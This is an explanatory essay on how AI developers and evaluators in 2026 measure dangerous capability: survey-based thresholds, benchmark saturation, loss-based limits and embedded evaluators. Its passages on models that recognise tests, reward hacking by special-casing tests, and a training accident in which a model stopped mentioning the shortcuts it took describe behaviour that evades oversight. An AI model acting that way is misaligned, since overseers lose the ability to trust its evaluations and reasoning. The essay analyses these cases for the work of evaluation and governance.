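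The survey's wording may have pushed staff towards reassuring answers. Its title included the safety level at stake, and staff read in the opening line that their answers were a main input to the decision. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought the effect was probably small.

Following up with the five had a similar problem. Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers suggested danger, so someone who had misread the question and ticked "unlikely" would have stayed in the count. It is good practice to check an answer that conflicts with a person's other answers, and METR, which saw summaries of the conversations, found no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

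One of the five never directly answered the question again. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the response as a no. METR objected that 15 people had put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one had not answered. METR considered this a significant fault in the original report, but dropped the objection from the second version of the review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

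Other objections concerned the steps between the questions. METR thought AI research would probably be automated before other dangerous fields, but wanted an argument for this that used evidence from those fields. It also pointed out that AI progress could speed up enormously without full automation. People could still choose the direction of research while AI systems did all the programming, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results, and the dangers would be much the same. A survey about completely replacing a junior researcher could miss such a case.

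METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish this. It said it would probably have disagreed if the report had been its only evidence. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 was automating a dangerous field of research.

Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, even though its test was poor. The months of public use are good evidence about Opus 4.6, but they came too late to inform the decision to release it. A developer that relies on such evidence learns whether its judgment was sound only after release.

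The review was limited because METR relied partly on material that Anthropic chose to share, and because Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic did not veto or remove anything, and METR said it wanted future agreements to allow only the removal of sensitive information.

### Taking the precautions anyway

A wrong answer to the survey would have mattered less than it might seem. For a model that crossed AI R&D-4, the policy then in force required a certain level of security against theft, which Anthropic already had in place for Opus 4.6. The policy also required a written case that the company had reduced the risks from a model pursuing the wrong goals to an acceptable level.

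When it released Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised to write such a case for every later model that was clearly more capable, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. It said this would let it comply with its policy "without making difficult calls about edge cases". Anthropic would no longer have to rely heavily on its tests for AI R&D-4.

When a test can no longer show whether a model has crossed a threshold, it is sensible for the developer to act as though it has. This works only while the developer can afford the precautions. A written case takes some staff time, but the next threshold up called for protecting the model from theft by governments.

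The written case also needs checking. METR (2026) reviewed the case for Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's own misbehaviour was very low but not negligible. It found several supporting claims weak and again based some of its confidence on weeks of public use without a major incident.

### How Anthropic rewrote the threshold

Anthropic had been loosening the link between particular tests and particular decisions since October 2024, when its second policy replaced the requirement to use tests chosen in advance with a requirement to make a case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic disclosed at the time that some of its earlier tests had left out basic methods for drawing out a model's full abilities, and that its tests in one area had not been designed to provide the promised sixfold safety margin. It also lengthened the testing interval from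 three months to six because teams had been rushing.

The rewrite of 24 February 2026 went further by removing the entry-level researcher from the policy and setting a threshold based on the speed of AI progress. Anthropic revised that threshold twice in the next five months. The company publishes marked-up copies of most revisions.

| Edition | When a model or group of models crosses the threshold for automated research |
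|---|---|
| 2.2, May 2025 | It can do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. (A higher threshold covered a dramatic acceleration of AI progress.) |
| 3.0, February 2026 | It could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018–2024, into one. |
| 3.1, April 2026 | It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI's help and automation is a plausible cause. |
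| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.1, but progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. |

The wording in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) was ambiguous, as readers soon noticed. It could mean that AI doubled the pace of progress or that it doubled researchers' productivity. The second is a much lower bar, because doubling research effort does not necessarily double progress.

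Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) settled on the pace of progress and gave an example. If more computation and better methods each normally give developers a threefold gain per year, the combined annual gain is ninefold. At twice that pace, developers would make two years' gains in one year, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

To illustrate the July change, suppose AI capabilities once improved by 10 points a year at their fastest. Other sources of progress then weaken, and the pace would fall to 5 without AI's help, but AI systems doing research keep it at 10. That is twice the pace without them, which meets the April test for speed. The July test would require a pace of 20, twice the earlier peak.

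According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. If AI's contribution only offsets a slowdown elsewhere, progress may well continue at the same speed. Version 3.4 requires that further acceleration seem "likely", while the April text required only that it be possible. Anthropic conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

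The July version of the threshold is easier to measure, because people can compare this year's pace of AI progress with an earlier one, but they can't observe how fast AI would have progressed without AI's help. The July version is also harder to cross, so an outsider can't easily tell whether the change was an honest correction or was made because it was convenient. Anthropic could help by stating, whenever it changes a threshold, whether its current models would have crossed the old one.

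Other parts of the policy also depend on whether a model has crossed this threshold. If a Risk Report covers such a model and leaves out important information, Anthropic must obtain a full outside review of the report. Anthropic's promises to delay development in certain circumstances, for example when it has a clear lead over competitors, apply to the same models. Making the threshold harder to cross therefore postpones these duties as well.

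In April, version 3.2 of the policy gave Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request an outside review at any time. The trust had not used that power for the August 2026 Risk Report, according to the commentator thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

In May, version 3.3 changed the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons to include less destructive weapons but require a larger contribution from the model. The earlier text covered models that could "significantly help" expert teams cause far more damage than COVID-19. The new text covers weapons that could do about as much damage as COVID-19 or more, but only if the model can stand in for one of the few hundred specialists in the world whom a team would otherwise need.

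Anthropic replaced the saturated tasks with staff judgment and has been trying to fix the threshold. It has also begun measuring how much its models speed up real work inside the company, which is closer to what it wants to know than the tasks or the survey. METR recommended tracking similar figures, such as how quickly algorithms become more efficient and how much developers spend on research.

A company's own judgment does not always favour it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low. But readers who disagree with a judgment have less to check than they would with a score.

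### Saturation in sixty benchmarks

Anthropic's tasks were not unusual. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text-based benchmarks that developers and researchers use widely. They call a benchmark saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest that anyone seems able to reach. The index they use to measure this compares the best model's score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

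R = (s₁ − s₅) / (standard error of the difference)

saturation = e^(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap between the models is small compared with the uncertainty in their scores. On a 400-question benchmark where the best model scores 90%, a fifth-best model scoring 88% gives an index of 0.96, which the researchers call very high, and one scoring 70% gives an index of 0.07, which they call low.

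The survey paper *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation by this measure, including 14 with very high saturation.

The count depends a good deal on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated uncertainty. To stop the largest benchmarks from dominating, they treated each benchmark as if it had only the square root of its actual number of questions, which turns the 400 questions in the example above into 20. With all 400, the index for scores of 90% and 88% would be 0.44, only moderate. When they used the actual question counts for every benchmark, the benchmarks stayed in nearly the same order, but only 18% kept the same label. Using the actual counts can only lower the index, so "nearly half" is probably towards the high end.

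The index also doesn't distinguish a benchmark that models have mastered from one on which they are all stuck at the same low score. The researchers call the second case stagnation, and a new kind of model may end it.

The findings about causes are tentative. Keeping the questions private did not seem to protect a benchmark, but only four of the 60 were private. Benchmarks that experts put together resisted saturation better. Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be saturated (54.5% of those over five years old, against 42.9% of those under two), but *EvalSafetyGap* notes that this difference was not statistically significant.

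Saturation is a problem for a test meant to rule out danger, because the test can no longer clear the leading models. It can still clear weaker ones. Anthropic's old tasks, for example, would presumably still show that a small model cannot replace a researcher, but few people were worried about small models. On a valid test of a useful skill, saturation can be good news, because it probably means the leading models have learned the skill.

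### Models that recognise a test

Saturation is easy to notice because the scores are near the top. But a model that realises it is being tested may behave well during the test and differently afterwards, and its scores will look the same as those of a model that always behaves well.

This matters most for alignment evaluations, which examine how a model chooses to behave. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic introduced in November, considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

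That figure describes what the model considered, and a model might wonder whether it is being tested without changing its behavior. It is hard to tell whether the suspicion made a difference. A hypothetical model misbehaves in 10% of the cases where it suspects nothing and never when it suspects a test. If it is suspicious in 960 of 1,000 test cases, it misbehaves about four times in the other 40, and researchers measure a rate of 0.4%. If it is suspicious only 5% of the time in ordinary use, its real rate there is 9.5%, almost 24 times as high.

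If suspicion did not affect the model's behavior, the measured rate would be accurate. Researchers could try to check this by comparing the cases in which the model was suspicious with those in which it was not, but they would have only 40 of the latter. Those 40 might also differ in other ways, such as giving the model less opportunity to do harm.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to recognise a laboratory test and change how the car ran. A language model may learn to recognise tests during training without anyone designing it to. But the Volkswagen software was shown to change the cars' emissions, while the 96% figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaves differently when it recognises a test.

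Anthropic tried to suppress Opus 4.5's and Opus 4.6's internal representations of being in a test, then examined how the models behaved. This helps only if the researchers found the right representations and suppressing them doesn't disturb anything else. Researchers can also study models in real use, as emissions researchers did when they measured vehicles on the road.

AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, based partly on 25 interviews with experts, distinguishes between auditing models before release, monitoring them during use and investigating incidents afterwards. A model's suspicion that it is being tested undermines audits most directly. Monitoring and investigations can reveal what the model does outside a test, but some of the harm may already have happened.

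Models also increasingly help run the tests. Under time pressure, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to debug the software used to evaluate it and to analyse the results. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such access to influence its own assessment, but did not think this posed a significant risk because it had found no sign that Opus 4.6 had dangerous goals. It would then be relying on some of its tests to show that the model had not interfered with the others.

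### A penalty that taught a model to keep quiet

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of problems. For example, a model might write that it will make a program pass its tests by special-casing them instead of fixing the bug. The written reasoning is a proxy for what the model is doing, and it is useful as long as the model mentions the shortcuts it takes.

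Google described an accident with this proxy in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A model can reduce such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less, and training rewards both. The model doesn't need to intend to hide anything. If reasoning that omits the shortcut scores better, training makes it more common. Of the four failure types, this is mainly a causal failure, because the penalty acted on written signs of shortcuts and weakened their connection to the shortcuts themselves.

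Counting only the shortcuts that the model discussed would have shown a large improvement, but at least part of it came from the model not mentioning shortcuts it took. The percentages alone don't show how the total number of shortcuts changed, and a single accident is weaker evidence than a planned experiment repeated on several models. Still, this is an unusually clear case of divergence, because Google gave figures for both the shortcuts that the model discussed and those it didn't.

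To count shortcuts that a model does not mention, a developer needs a way to detect them other than reading the model's reasoning. Without one, a developer would have recorded only the 61% fall.

Google cited the accident as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. This rule protects the reasoning as evidence but makes training harder, because developers who read about a shortcut there can penalize it only if they can also recognise it in what the model does.

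## Pretraining loss and open evidence as bases for AI limits, 2026

OpenAI, like Google, reads its models' written reasoning to catch misbehaviour, but expects this to become less reliable as the models improve. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers agree on limits for their models and commit not to cross them until they can understand and monitor the models well enough.

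He would base the limits on pretraining loss "and other measurements". Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, before later training turns it into a useful assistant. It would serve as a proxy for how capable a model is likely to be, and therefore how hard to oversee.

### What the loss figures show

A language model reads text in tokens and gives every possible next token a probability. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then:

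loss = average of −ln p

A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69. At 25% the loss would be 1.39. Perplexity, the word in Pachocki's title, is e raised to the power of the loss (2 and 4 in these cases), so it contains the same information.

OpenAI measured its models on some of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. The table shows some of the results. The full results are in the Japanese news report *AI開発に共通の上限を、OpenAI主任科学者が提案 指標「パープレキシティ」の社内値を公開* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The last column is a geometric average, calculated on the report's assumption that OpenAI used natural logarithms.

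| Date | Model | Loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 0.986 | 37% |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 0.913 | 40% |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 0.888 | 41% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.848 | 43% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.783 | 46% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
| November 2026 | Unnamed internal model | 0.732 | 48% |

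The loss fell by 0.025 in the 33 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 and by 0.127 in the next 11 months, about 15 times as fast. Pachocki attributed most of this to long-running research and spending on computers, and a smaller part to help from AI.

OpenAI's chief scientist proposed basing limits on pretraining loss because, in his view, most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, and later methods mainly harness it. He also argued that benchmarks go out of date, since today's tests would tell us almost nothing about GPT-2, while loss was informative then and still is. His third reason was that new abilities have appeared as loss fell. *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that writing out reasoning began to help at about GPT-4's level, and that OpenAI saw large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics once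 loss fell below 0.8.

Pachocki expects another jump in abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what the new abilities will be. At the 2026 pace, OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.70 in about three months. In addition to the limits, he wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such a model and what to publish before anyone uses it. Under his proposal, developers could pass a limit after reaching a milestone, such as finding a successor to reading the model's reasoning.

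### Four weaknesses he named himself

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list the problems that Pachocki conceded:

- It is hard to compare the loss of one company's models with another's.
- The number is remote from any evaluation a developer could act on. A loss of 0.70 doesn't tell anyone whether a model can help make a weapon.
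- It leaves out progress made after pretraining.
- Nobody knows how low it can go. Some of any text is unpredictable, so the loss can never reach zero, but the floor is unknown.

Researchers have had some success with the second problem. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found that they could predict accuracy on several popular tasks directly from the training budget, provided the ratio of training tokens to parameters stayed fixed. This helps with abilities that already have a test, but Pachocki is more worried about those that nobody is testing for.

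Even OpenAI's own series may not be fully consistent. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) relays a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact of the measurement. The post expresses doubt about this but notes that OpenAI admits to having used little held-out data.

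### Tokens and words

An invented example shows why tokens matter so much. Two models read the same text, and Model B's software cuts it into smaller pieces.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per token | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Tokens per word | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Loss per word | 0.91 | 0.96 |

Model B has a lower loss per token than Model A, but it predicts the text worse. Small tokens are often easy to guess, such as the one that follows "encyclop". A limit of 0.65 per token would stop Model B and allow Model A, the better predictor.

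On the day of the proposal, David Manheim, who co-wrote the classification of Goodhart failures into four kinds, pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. A naive comparison would therefore put Anthropic's models much closer to any limit. Three OpenAI employees quickly replied that they had not yet made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. Manheim answered that a company acting in good faith shouldn't leave its rivals to explain why its rule is unfair to them.

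The employees were right about the arithmetic, which only takes a count of words. Choosing the text is harder. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset, but it would have to stay secret. A developer can cheat on an ordinary benchmark by training on its questions. Under a limit on loss, a developer gains by doing badly, so if it knew what was in the dataset, it could leave similar text out of its training.

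### Equal loss, different ability

On 4 December Kaplan of Anthropic replied to Pachocki and published the company's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

First, pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. Kaplan compared losses with scores on Anthropic's index of overall ability. The figures below are from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news item.

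| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had agreed on a pretraining loss limit of 0.88, it would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher on an index owned by a competitor of OpenAI. OpenAI's own curve also suggests that pretraining loss can miss gains in capability, since its loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while models learned to reason at length.

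Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily make a model's loss look worse. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never writes the letter Z gives every token containing one a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that at once but might miss a subtler change. Suppose a developer takes a model with a loss of 0.69 and trains it to give the right token a thousandth of the usual probability in 1% of cases. The loss rises by 0.01 × ln 1000, or about 0.07, to 0.76. Judged by its loss, a model from the range that worries Pachocki would then look like GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI has already released.

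His third objection is that a cap on pretraining may push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) reports that the company has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed reinforcement learning earlier in the year to make it safer, and it would be unfortunate if a cap gave them a reason to speed it up again.

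Kaplan would keep loss and also track a model's ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These added measures are closer to what people worry about, but they need far more judgment, and Anthropic has already rewritten its threshold for the speed of AI research more than once. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, gave three related figures for the company: how much research AI does, how well staff oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

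### Why a flawed limit might still help

Larsen, Lifland and Westover, who work on AI forecasts at the AI Futures Project, analysed a simple version of the proposal, in which nobody trains a model with a lower loss for at least a few months. They concluded that it would be good but not as good as some alternatives.

They largely accept the objections. They think it is plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build still smarter systems despite the limit. They also describe an "overhang", in which companies would keep finding better training methods that they were not allowed to use in full. AI ability could then jump if the limit ended, or if someone broke it or stole the methods. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports a similar warning from Anthropic.

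Larsen and colleagues argue that the objections show the limit to be incomplete rather than harmful, because it would still slow development while it lasted. A later jump would make the limit worse than none only if the jump did more harm than the extra time did good. They expect auditors to catch blatant gaming, after which the parties could amend the standard. Auditors could read the training code and data, and could train the model a little further to see whether the developer had hidden some of its ability. But Larsen and colleagues admit that "gaming" may be hard to define, since a company might have ordinary reasons to change its tokens or to train for something other than predicting the next token.

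They support the limit only if it has a referee. They also want the limit to restrict the build-up of unused methods.

Their argument is fairly convincing for a pause of a few months. It is weaker for a limit that lasts years, because companies would have time to adapt and a limit everyone already follows could make it harder to win support for a better one. The three think the benefit of any real standard probably outweighs that last risk.

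A loss limit has one advantage over a limit on training compute, because it accounts for more efficient pretraining. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a different compute limit, which would restrict how much of its computing power a company spends on making models more capable. They wrote their definition for companies that would try to get around it, so it counts doubtful cases as capabilities work, but somebody would still have to classify the company's activities.

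### Publishing the evidence first

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks much of this discussion starts in the wrong place. Cotra's personal essay from September, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), argues that outsiders can't yet "verify" or "audit" AI companies' safety because the companies don't make claims precise enough to check. There is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training only taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

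She eventually wants common standards, enforced across the industry and between countries. But she thinks people first need to know how large the risk is, what companies are doing about it and whether those measures work. She therefore thinks outside investigators should behave like scientists, looking for evidence in many ways and publishing as much of it as they can.

Cotra expects three benefits. Companies could copy each other's methods and learn whether they work, which is legally and socially awkward to arrange in private. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from moving fast, could help set standards. And the public could judge whether evaluators had been careless or too friendly to the company, which is hard to do when they publish only a verdict.

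OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) asks evaluators to state what claim a test supports and how they checked that the result was valid. It reports that METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that the model had passed some of the tasks by exploiting shortcuts, and without those passes the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Publishing only the estimate can hide such problems, but a reader who can see which passes METR rejected, and why, can disagree with its decision.

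Complete openness isn't possible because companies have secrets to protect and evaluators have limited time. METR's own report on the Hugging Face break-in described its methods but did not include its prompts or code. Publishing evidence also doesn't stop anyone from training a model, so until there is a standard, Cotra's approach leaves companies to decide whether to train one.

The two approaches can work together. Cotra welcomed OpenAI's figures and called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around". The debate over those figures is decent evidence for her view. Within two weeks of OpenAI publishing them, outsiders had found the problem with tokens, Anthropic had released its own curve, and Kaplan had shown how far ability can vary at the same loss. If the companies had agreed on a limit in private, they might have discovered these problems only after adopting it.

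### Evaluators inside the companies

Much of the evidence Cotra wants exists only inside the companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, so testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic promised in September to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised the same.

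Anthropic began giving outside evaluators internal access in October, starting with six people from METR, who have company equipment, desks and much the same access as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it wants outsiders to see the material and publish reasoned conclusions. METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic no longer has the veto it held over METR's earlier review of Anthropic's staff survey. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require some redactions.

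Amodei compared the arrangement to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and too many personal ties to AI companies, a problem METR has partly disclosed. These are good reasons not to call METR a regulator, but they don't make what it publishes wrong. Anthropic concedes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay for them.

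OpenAI kept more control. In November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce describes its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff get six weeks of access to a handful of models, including their raw reasoning, and to some of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on any request for more access, and can ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce takes no payment and may tell the public what OpenAI refused. It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report.

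Transluce says that this is not employee-like access, and many safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of the promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agreed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but was glad that OpenAI had chosen credible groups without being forced to.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on them during training, in tests and in use inside the company. In December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had reduced the scope to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterization (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI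 Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that such narrow access might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. Apollo had insisted on the right to describe the limits of its work publicly, so outsiders at least know about the dispute.

### Who decides, and what would retire the measure

The proposals differ in who judges and who can change the rules. The last column gives, for each proposal, a suggested finding that ought to end reliance on it.

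| Proposal | Who adjudicates | Who can amend it | What ought to retire it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pachocki's loss limit | He names nobody | The developers, by agreement | A model that stays within the limit gains the abilities it was meant to hold back |
| The AI Futures version | A third party | The parties to the standard | The same, or gaming that auditors can't detect |
| Kaplan's wider set of measures | Companies, with outside evaluators watching some of the figures | Each company, unless they agree on a common set | Serious incidents that none of the measures anticipated |
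| Cotra's open evidence | Anyone able to read it | Evaluators and companies, as methods improve | Outside experts still can't tell good safety work from bad |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic | METR on the findings, Anthropic on what to do about them | Anthropic | The evaluators miss a serious problem they had the access to find |
| OpenAI's pilots | The assessors on the findings, OpenAI on access | OpenAI and each assessor | Access too narrow to answer the question |

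Pachocki's milestone marks when developers may pass a limit, but not when they should stop trusting loss. It is also a second proxy, because somebody would have to decide that a successor to reading a model's reasoning works well enough, and the companies best placed to judge would be waiting to train their next model. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, doubted that anyone could soon produce strong evidence that it was safe to resume.

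The developers could agree in advance on what evidence would count against using loss. For example, they could stop using it on its own if two models with the same loss differed by 15 points on an ability index. GPT-4o and o1 already differ by 15.5. This doesn't refute Pachocki's proposal, because he always meant to use other measurements as well, but it makes the choice of those measurements at least as important as the loss figure.

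Of the current arrangements, Transluce's pilot comes closest to looking for a finding of this kind, because it is meant to check how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating. But if the tests turned out to fail only on an unreleased OpenAI model, the board committee would learn of it and the public would not.
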